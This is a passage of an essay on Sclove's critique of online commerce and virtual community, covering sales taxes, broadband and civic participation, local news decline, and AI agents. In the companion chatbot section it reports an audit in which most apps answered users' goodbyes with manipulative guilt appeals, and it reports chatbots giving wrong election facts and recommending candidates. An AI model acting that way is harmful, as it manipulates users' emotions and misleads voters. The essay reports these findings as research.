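Sclove proposed a tax on online and mail-order sales. Part of the money would go to municipalities for things like benches, playgrounds, public toilets, theater and meeting halls. Another part could go to people on low incomes, who would otherwise lose most from a sales tax. If the revenue grew large enough, governments could cut income or property taxes. The tax would slow the move online by raising prices there, and would pay for places where people meet. Sclove did not suggest a rate or say how to divide the money among towns.

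Sclove defended the proposed tax by distinguishing consumers, who look for the best deal for themselves, from citizens, who ask whether the result serves the common good. He thought the citizen's judgment should prevail in public policy. Greenfield's vote offers some support for the distinction. If a Wal-Mart would have attracted enough local customers to be profitable, some people probably voted against a store they would have used. But the vote was close, and citizens who consider the common good may still decide that cheap and convenient shopping is worth more than a busier downtown.

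In her 1997 reply to the highway essay, Baase objected that such taxes involved "a huge degree of coercion, restricting the freedom of both businesses and consumers". Her words are quoted from Sclove's account, so they may not represent her whole case. Sclove answered that a tax makes an activity more expensive without prohibiting it, and that elected representatives are entitled to levy one. He also complained that she considered businesses and consumers but left out citizens.

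Sclove's main reply compared the proposal to green taxes, which make polluters pay for damage they would otherwise leave to others. Nobody thinks clean air reduces freedom, he argued, and a tax on online sales would likewise preserve the choice to live and shop locally. He wrote that Baase imagined people choosing between paying the tax and using the internet freely, when in his view they had to choose between paying somewhat more online and gradually losing much of life offline.

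Sclove uses "coercive" in a different sense from Baase. A tax collector can force people to pay, but a shopper who goes elsewhere forces nobody, even if the shop later closes, and other customers have no right to that shopper's money. The economist David Henderson took this view on Econlib in 2018. A reader had described a town where local stores charged 10 percent more but offered personal service and community, until a Wal-Mart opened and many of them closed. Henderson replied that free markets let people make those tradeoffs.

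No single shopper can choose to have a lively downtown, which is a problem for Henderson's answer. Each shopper can only decide where to buy shoes, and that decision makes almost no difference to whether the local shoe shop survives. This collective action problem gives Sclove a reason for public action that does not depend on calling other people's shopping coercive. The reason holds only if residents together lose more than they gain from better deals, which Sclove assumes without showing.

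Another difficulty is that, in standard economics, shop closures alone do not justify the tax. When a website takes a customer from a bookstore, the website gains part of what the bookstore loses, and the customer gets a better deal. Economists call the bookstore's loss a *pecuniary externality* because it occurs through prices and sales. They do not normally regard such a loss as a market failure, since otherwise every successful new business would owe its rivals compensation.

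The civic harm Sclove describes, if it exists, can fill this gap. The price of a book bought online doesn't include any resulting loss of local ties or political influence, which also affects neighbors who bought nothing. Such a loss resembles pollution much more than a competitor's lost sales do. But a green tax should match the damage, and nobody has estimated the civic damage from an online purchase. The benefits are easier to estimate. Research cited by Chava and colleagues estimated that the wider choice at online bookstores alone was worth $731 million to $1.03 billion to consumers in 2000.

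The tax would also apply to an order from a local bookstore's website, even though the money stayed in town, but not to a purchase at the Wal-Mart in Sclove's example. A tax on large distant companies, whether they sell online or in stores, would fit his argument better.

### Sales tax before and after *Wayfair*

When Sclove wrote, the law favored distant sellers. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that a state could not make a company collect its sales tax unless the company had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Buyers still owed the tax, but few paid it. Morris (1998), in *Can Communities Survive Electronic Commerce?*, estimated that this gave distant sellers a cost advantage of 6 to 8 percent over Main Street stores and had cost state and local governments more than $4 billion in 1997. Senator John McCain and the House majority leader, Dick Armey, proposed going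 further by permanently exempting e-commerce from existing sales taxes.

The Supreme Court abandoned the physical-presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* in 2018. South Dakota's law covered sellers with more than $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year in the state, and other states soon passed similar laws. They also made online marketplaces collect the tax for the merchants who use them.

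*Wayfair* ended the special treatment that Sclove had called irrational, but it did not create the tax he proposed. It lets a state treat a distant seller like a local one for sales tax, and the money goes wherever sales tax revenue normally goes. Sclove wanted a charge "targeted specifically" at a social harm, with some of the proceeds reserved for civic life. He blurred the difference by also attacking the "refusal to tax e-commerce". The difference matters legally because a federal law that Congress made permanent in 2016 forbids states and towns from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A state tax on online sales alone would probably violate that law, so Congress would have to levy the tax itself or change the law.

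Equal taxation did not noticeably slow online shopping. The online share of retail sales rose from 9.6 percent in the quarter of the *Wayfair* decision to 11.9 percent in early 2020, mostly before the pandemic. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon was already collecting tax on its own sales in every state with a sales tax. Still, a tax large enough to protect downtowns would probably have to be well above the ordinary sales tax rate.

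### Marketplaces and AI shopping agents

Sclove expected a few large companies to replace small ones. He did not discuss online marketplaces, where small merchants sell through a large company that may also compete with them. The National Research Council noted early on that low entry costs help small businesses get started online, while network effects let the biggest companies dominate. A shop in a small town can now sell to the whole country through Amazon. Its owner may keep earning a living there and paying local taxes even if no customer visits the shop. In such cases, local business no longer supports local social life in the way Sclove described.

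His argument about distant power still applies, though this extension is an inference. The marketplace sets the fees and decides which products buyers see first, and a town council has no say in either. State, federal and European regulators have influence over the marketplace that Greenfield does not. In 2022 Amazon promised European regulators that it would not use merchants' private sales data in its competing retail business. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it punished merchants for offering lower prices elsewhere, which Amazon denies.

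AI shopping agents, programs that compare products and can place orders for a user, are too new for there to be much evidence of their effect on local shops. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that shoppers most often named price or a discount as their reason for choosing where to complete a purchase made with AI help. If agents mainly search for the lowest price, they could strengthen the cybernetic Wal-Mart effect by removing the habits and small inconveniences that keep people buying nearby. They could also help local shops by finding the right item in a nearby store, if small shops publish their stock in a form agents can read. Both possibilities are conjecture. A user who wants to support local shops could also tell an agent to buy locally whenever the price is within, say, 5 percent of the cheapest offer. But the collective action problem would remain, because one person's instruction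 would do little to keep a shop open unless many neighbors gave the same one.

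## Virtual communities and local self-government

Online shopping threatens a town's self-government indirectly, by putting its shops out of business. In the "Cybersobriety" pages of *Democracy and Technology*, Sclove described a more direct threat, that people might move their social lives onto networks and neglect the place where they live. He was responding to enthusiastic press reports about electronic communities that spanned continents. He gave five reasons to doubt that such communities could replace local ones as the foundation of a democracy.

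### Five arguments in two pages

Sclove argued that electronic media lose part of an experience when they break it into separate parts, such as sound and image, and transmit them for the recipient to put back together. He thought some of the experience lay in a setting that was, in a phrase quoted in *Anti-Utopianism*, "tacit, open-textured, and non-specifiable", and so could not be transmitted. He concluded that the reassembled whole is "in some fundamental sense, less than the original", as Elon University quotes him, and he expected this to hold even for advanced virtual reality. This is plausible when online contact replaces a meeting in person, but it matters much less when the alternative is no contact at all, as it often is for people who live far apart or are too ill to travel.

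Sclove also thought that screens encourage bad civic habits, including escapism, passivity, withdrawal from other people and "confusing watching with doing" (Elon University has the full list). If so, people who spend their evenings at a screen make poor citizens. His argument is weak in grouping computer monitors with televisions, because members of an online forum, unlike television viewers, can answer back.

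Sclove next argued that because any member can quit a virtual community instantly, and the whole community can disappear just as fast, its relationships might be less stable and less "thick", meaning less rooted in shared meaning and history. People's psychological and moral development could suffer as a result. In the passage Elon University reproduces, he granted that easy exit is also a strength. The writer Andrew Shapiro, in *The Net That Binds*, agreed that people who cannot easily move away have a stronger reason to get along. Shapiro also argued that people who wander from one online group to another may form weak bonds far away at the expense of strong bonds nearby. This was his answer to the objection that weak online ties do not threaten strong local ones.

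Sclove pointed out that however far people's friendships reach, they still live in one place and depend materially on others there. He thought it "morally hazardous" to befriend distant people if that meant growing indifferent to neighbors. According to Elon University, his example was Silicon Valley, one of the most wired regions in the world, where he saw such indifference. But one region is weak evidence, and long working hours or frequent moves could explain the indifference just as well.

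Sclove's last argument was that a democratic community gives people a social foundation for governing themselves, so its boundaries should roughly match those of the territory whose officials answer to its members. He held that networks that cross these boundaries can weaken residents' ability to govern the place they live in, while giving well-connected people private access to distant politicians.

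Only this argument depends on a theory of democracy. The others concern the quality of people's relationships and habits, so someone with no interest in politics could accept them all. Better technology might ease some of those worries, for example by conveying more context or keeping groups together longer. But it would not help local self-government and could weaken it, because people with close, absorbing friendships elsewhere may have less time for their town.

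### A town with an empty council chamber

An invented case shows how the local self-governance criterion works. Suppose that 300 of a town's 10,000 adults follow the council's business, attend its meetings and know one another well enough to organize. Over ten years, most of them become active in online groups devoted to climate policy, rare diseases or chess. They know more than they used to and have friends in many countries, but only 40 of them still follow the council. When the council proposes to sell the land along the river, only three residents and the buyer's lawyer attend the meeting.

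The residents can no longer act together on a decision their own council will make, even though the council still has all its legal powers and nobody has shut anyone out. Sclove meant this kind of loss when he wrote, as quoted by Elon University, of involvement in dispersed networks growing to "subvert a collective capacity to govern the locales people physically inhabit".

The criterion applies to residents as a group, so 260 people dropping out would not matter if 260 others had taken their places. It also requires the networks to be the cause, which they would not be if the council had moved its meetings to weekday mornings or if the online groups had merely replaced television. Attendance is only a rough measure, since residents who watch the meetings on video and argue about the river land on a town mailing list might govern themselves better than the original 300 did.

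Sclove would probably have been wary of moving politics online as well. According to Scott London's review, excerpted by Elon University, he warned that electronic town meetings reduce intimacy and the sense of face-to-face confrontation, and make manipulation by elites easier.

Towns do not control everything that affects them, which is a difficulty for the criterion. A factory upstream may pollute the river, and residents who want to stop it need allies in other places. Sclove accepted this, and wrote that networks could supplement local communities by reducing parochialism, helping isolated or marginalized groups, and letting communities coordinate and hold one another to account. But he thought that systems designed for such uses, especially ones that left local community intact, were "unlikely to emerge without concerted democratic struggle", as Elon University records. He therefore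 objected to letting telecommunities replace local ones and to leaving the design of these systems to the market. Citizens' panels were one way to contest the market's control over design.

Shapiro proposed a more specific design, "local gateways", which were websites where residents would start online, find local news and discussion, and then go anywhere else on the internet. One of his models was the Blacksburg Electronic Village in Virginia, a partnership of the town, a university and a telephone company. Most of Blacksburg's 36,000 residents took part, and the town used web surveys to ask them about spending priorities. Many earlier community networks had closed by the late 1990s, after cheap commercial services such as America Online drew their users away. This supports Sclove's suspicion that the market would not sustain local systems unaided.

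### Patients, hackers and telephone callers

In *Online Community and Democracy*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2017) defended virtual communities against critics who thought people could not form a real community without meeting in person. His main evidence came from his study in the 1990s of online groups for people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nervous system. On one bulletin board, with about 500 readers, patients and caregivers exchanged news of drug trials and comforted one another. They also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the association that lobbied on their behalf. Among other things, they wanted researchers to use past patients' records for comparison instead of giving some patients placebos.

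The ALS patients took an active part and did not leave quickly, and text on a screen gave them enough context to discuss dying. Their groups are good evidence against Sclove's claims about context, screens and easy exit, at least as general claims, but not against his argument about local self-government. ALS patients share a disease and a medical system, so a scattered group suits them well, but such a group cannot decide what a town does with its river land. Feenberg wanted to broaden the definition of politics to include negotiations between patients and medical researchers, but someone who accepts that definition can still worry about who attends the council.

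Feenberg also stressed how much users change a technology. In the early 1980s the French government distributed six million free Minitel terminals, which it intended for looking up telephone numbers, train times and official documents. Hackers added instant messaging, which soon became the most important use of the system. In *Virtual Community* (2004), Feenberg and the communication scholar Maria Bakardjieva argued that users were still shaping online community, so its early forms proved little about what the medium would become. This is a fair reply to any argument based on the networks of 1995. Sclove could respond that users are less able to reshape a system once a company has invested billions in it and owns the software.

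The sociologist Claude Fischer doubted that technologies have such large and uniform effects. In *America Calling*, his 1992 history of the telephone up to 1940, he found that Americans mostly used it to keep up relationships they already had, and that its effects on local life were modest and sometimes contradictory. *Claude Fischer and Raymond Williams*, an essay on his method, explains why he wanted to give up the word "impact". A car, for example, might speed up the pace of life or let a family take a leisurely trip and stop where they like.

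Fischer's history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including Sclove's. It is weaker evidence about the internet, because the telephone mostly connected two people at a time and did not compete with the local newspaper for readers or advertisements.

### What happened when places went online

A suburb outside Toronto provided an early test of whether going online makes people indifferent to their neighbors. In the late 1990s a group of companies offered free high-speed internet and a neighborhood mailing list to a new development of about 100 houses, but never connected some of the homes. The sociologists Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman compared connected and unconnected residents in *Neighboring in Netville* (2003). Connected residents knew about 25 neighbors by name, compared with about eight for the others, and regularly talked with about twice as many. They also used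 the mailing list to organize against the developer over problems with their homes.

Shapiro describes a similar result on a London street where Microsoft gave the residents computers and a way to write to one another. One participant went from knowing five or six people there to knowing at least 40.

Both cases count against the idea that online contact necessarily weakens local ties, and the Toronto protest suggests that such contact can help neighbors act together. But the Toronto study was small, and people who have just moved into a new suburb are unusually keen to meet their neighbors. Both networks also connected people who already lived near each other, so they are much better evidence for Sclove's concession that well-designed networks can support local community than against his fears about networks that connect people far apart.

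The effects of ordinary internet access look less encouraging. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019), in *Internet and Politics*, studied local elections in 7,707 English wards between 2006 and 2010. The share of British households with broadband rose from 6 percent in 2003 to 74 percent in 2011. Simply comparing wards would be misleading, because those with more broadband also had richer and better-educated residents, who vote more. The economists therefore used rainfall to estimate the effect of broadband. Rain damages telephone equipment and makes reliable broadband more expensive to provide, so it affected how many households had broadband for reasons unrelated to their interest in politics.

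Gavazza and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of households with broadband reduced turnout by about 0.21 points. Rainfall had no clear effect on turnout in local elections from 1996 to 2000, before broadband, which makes the result more credible. The estimate comes from local differences of around one point, which are too small to justify applying it to the whole rise in broadband, where it would imply a 14-point fall in turnout. The decline was concentrated in wards with more young, poor and less-educated residents. They also found, with less confidence, that councils with more broadband in their area spent and taxed less, and that spending on social housing and social services fell most.

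This is close to what Sclove feared for local self-government, but the cause appears to be different. The economists argue that the internet drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more news, and that younger and less-educated people were less likely to replace that news online. Someone who watches films instead of reading the local paper has not joined a distant community, so the finding fits Sclove's worry about screens and withdrawal at least as well as his worry about networks that cross political boundaries.

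Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2021) looked beyond voting in *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*. British broadband ran mostly over copper telephone wires, and its speed fell sharply with a home's distance from the local telephone exchange. Engineers had laid out that network in the 1930s, when this distance did not affect voice calls. The economists could therefore compare people near an exchange with those farther away, using surveys that followed the same households from 1997 to 2017.

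Once broadband had taken off, living 1.8 kilometers closer to the exchange made people 4.7 percent less likely to take part in civic organizations and 7.8 percent less likely to take part in volunteering associations and similar groups. Distance from the exchange had made no such difference before broadband. But faster internet had no significant effect on people's relationships with their friends, which counts against Sclove's broader claim that screens make people withdraw from others. People seem to have kept their friends while withdrawing from some of the organizations that matter most for governing a town.

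Social media did not obviously change this. Geraci and colleagues found about the same effects in the later years, after new kinds of online content had appeared. Research they cite on Italy, however, found that broadband at first reduced political engagement, while social media later encouraged new forms of it. A study of eastern Germany found no significant effect on social capital. Germany may have differed from Britain because Germans used the internet more for community affairs and keeping in touch, while the British used it more for shopping and entertainment. If so, neither the medium nor the distance it covers determines the result, and Feenberg and Fischer were right to distrust general claims about it. This explanation would also give some support to Sclove's view that a network built mainly for commerce is worse for civic life.

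### Craigslist and the local newspaper

Residents cannot govern a town well if they do not know what its officials are doing, and for a long time they depended on local newspapers to find out. Classified ads supplied 40 percent of American newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000. Craigslist, a website where most such ads are free to post, opened local sites across the country between 1995 and 2009. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) used the staggered openings to compare counties before and after Craigslist arrived in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*. They found that newspapers reliant on classified ads cut staff, including editors who covered politics, and lost readers, particularly those with a strong interest in politics.

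An earlier version of the study, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), found that papers that had relied most on classified advertisements lost 14 percent of their jobs. Affected papers mentioned their local members of Congress about 30 percent less often, but mentioned national party leaders as often as before. Readers did not make up the difference with news from other sources. Turnout in presidential and House elections did not change significantly, but voters became more likely to choose the same party for every office, and ideologically extreme candidates did better.

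The study is about Congress, so it bears only indirectly on town councils, although a newspaper that drops its politics editor probably covers the council less too. The study supports Sclove's conclusion about self-government but casts doubt on his explanation. Craigslist's sites were local, and people used them to sell sofas to others in the same area, so no distant community was competing for their loyalty. As in the cybernetic Wal-Mart effect, the harm came from local businesses losing revenue, and it reached newspaper readers who had never used Craigslist.

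### AI companions

Sclove wrote about networks that connect people with other people. A companion chatbot, an AI program that people use for friendship or emotional support, has no person at the other end. Applying "Cybersobriety" to these programs therefore extends his argument, and some parts of that argument apply better than others.

Sclove's worry about screens applies directly to chatbots, since a person might talk to one instead of going out. His worry about neighbors also applies, perhaps more strongly. A chatbot demands almost nothing, whereas a distant friend has troubles of their own and may need help, so someone who gets used to a chatbot might find neighbors more tiresome. His argument about local self-government applies much less well, because a chatbot user has not joined a dispersed community whose interests compete with the town's. The town would suffer if enough users stopped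 attending meetings, but the same would be true if people stayed home to watch television.

Sclove's point about easy exit needs some revision. Users can leave a chatbot whenever they like, and its owner can shut it down, but companies have a reason to make leaving harder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, that kept people talking longer.

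The evidence on loneliness is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomized study of chatbot users. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but socializing less with other people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for initial differences between participants.

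This is only tentative support for Sclove. The researchers had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the average changes. Participants also chose how long to use the chatbot, and those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have used it more.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a better comparison, randomly assigning 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. Three weeks is a short time for people to lose touch with their neighbors, but the follow-up result is a reason to be cautious about blaming companionship for what may be the general appeal of screens.

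### Asking a chatbot about local politics

Chatbots may affect local self-government more as sources of information than as friends. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, polling places and lists of candidates in the United States vary by state, county and even precinct, and change from one election to the next. A model that is reliable on national politics may still give a voter the wrong polling place.

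Just before the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. Chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, which raised concerns that they could influence people's votes. McQue also cites a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year, in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users said they used them to search for information.

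Tests of chatbots' accuracy on elections give very different results, probably in part because they use different questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. CyberScoop describes tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which two models made no errors. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time, and fewer than 40 percent of answers linked to a state election website. Incomplete lists are a particular problem in local races, where voters may have no other easy way to learn who is running.

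Used carefully, the same technology can make local politics easier to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, prepared to vote in a school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking an AI system which candidate was the best match for him. Someone too busy to attend could take part in local politics this way, and Sclove hoped networks might supplement local community in ways like this. But Rand could do it only because somebody had recorded the forum. A chatbot has little local information to work from where the newspaper has cut its politics editors and nobody films the meetings.
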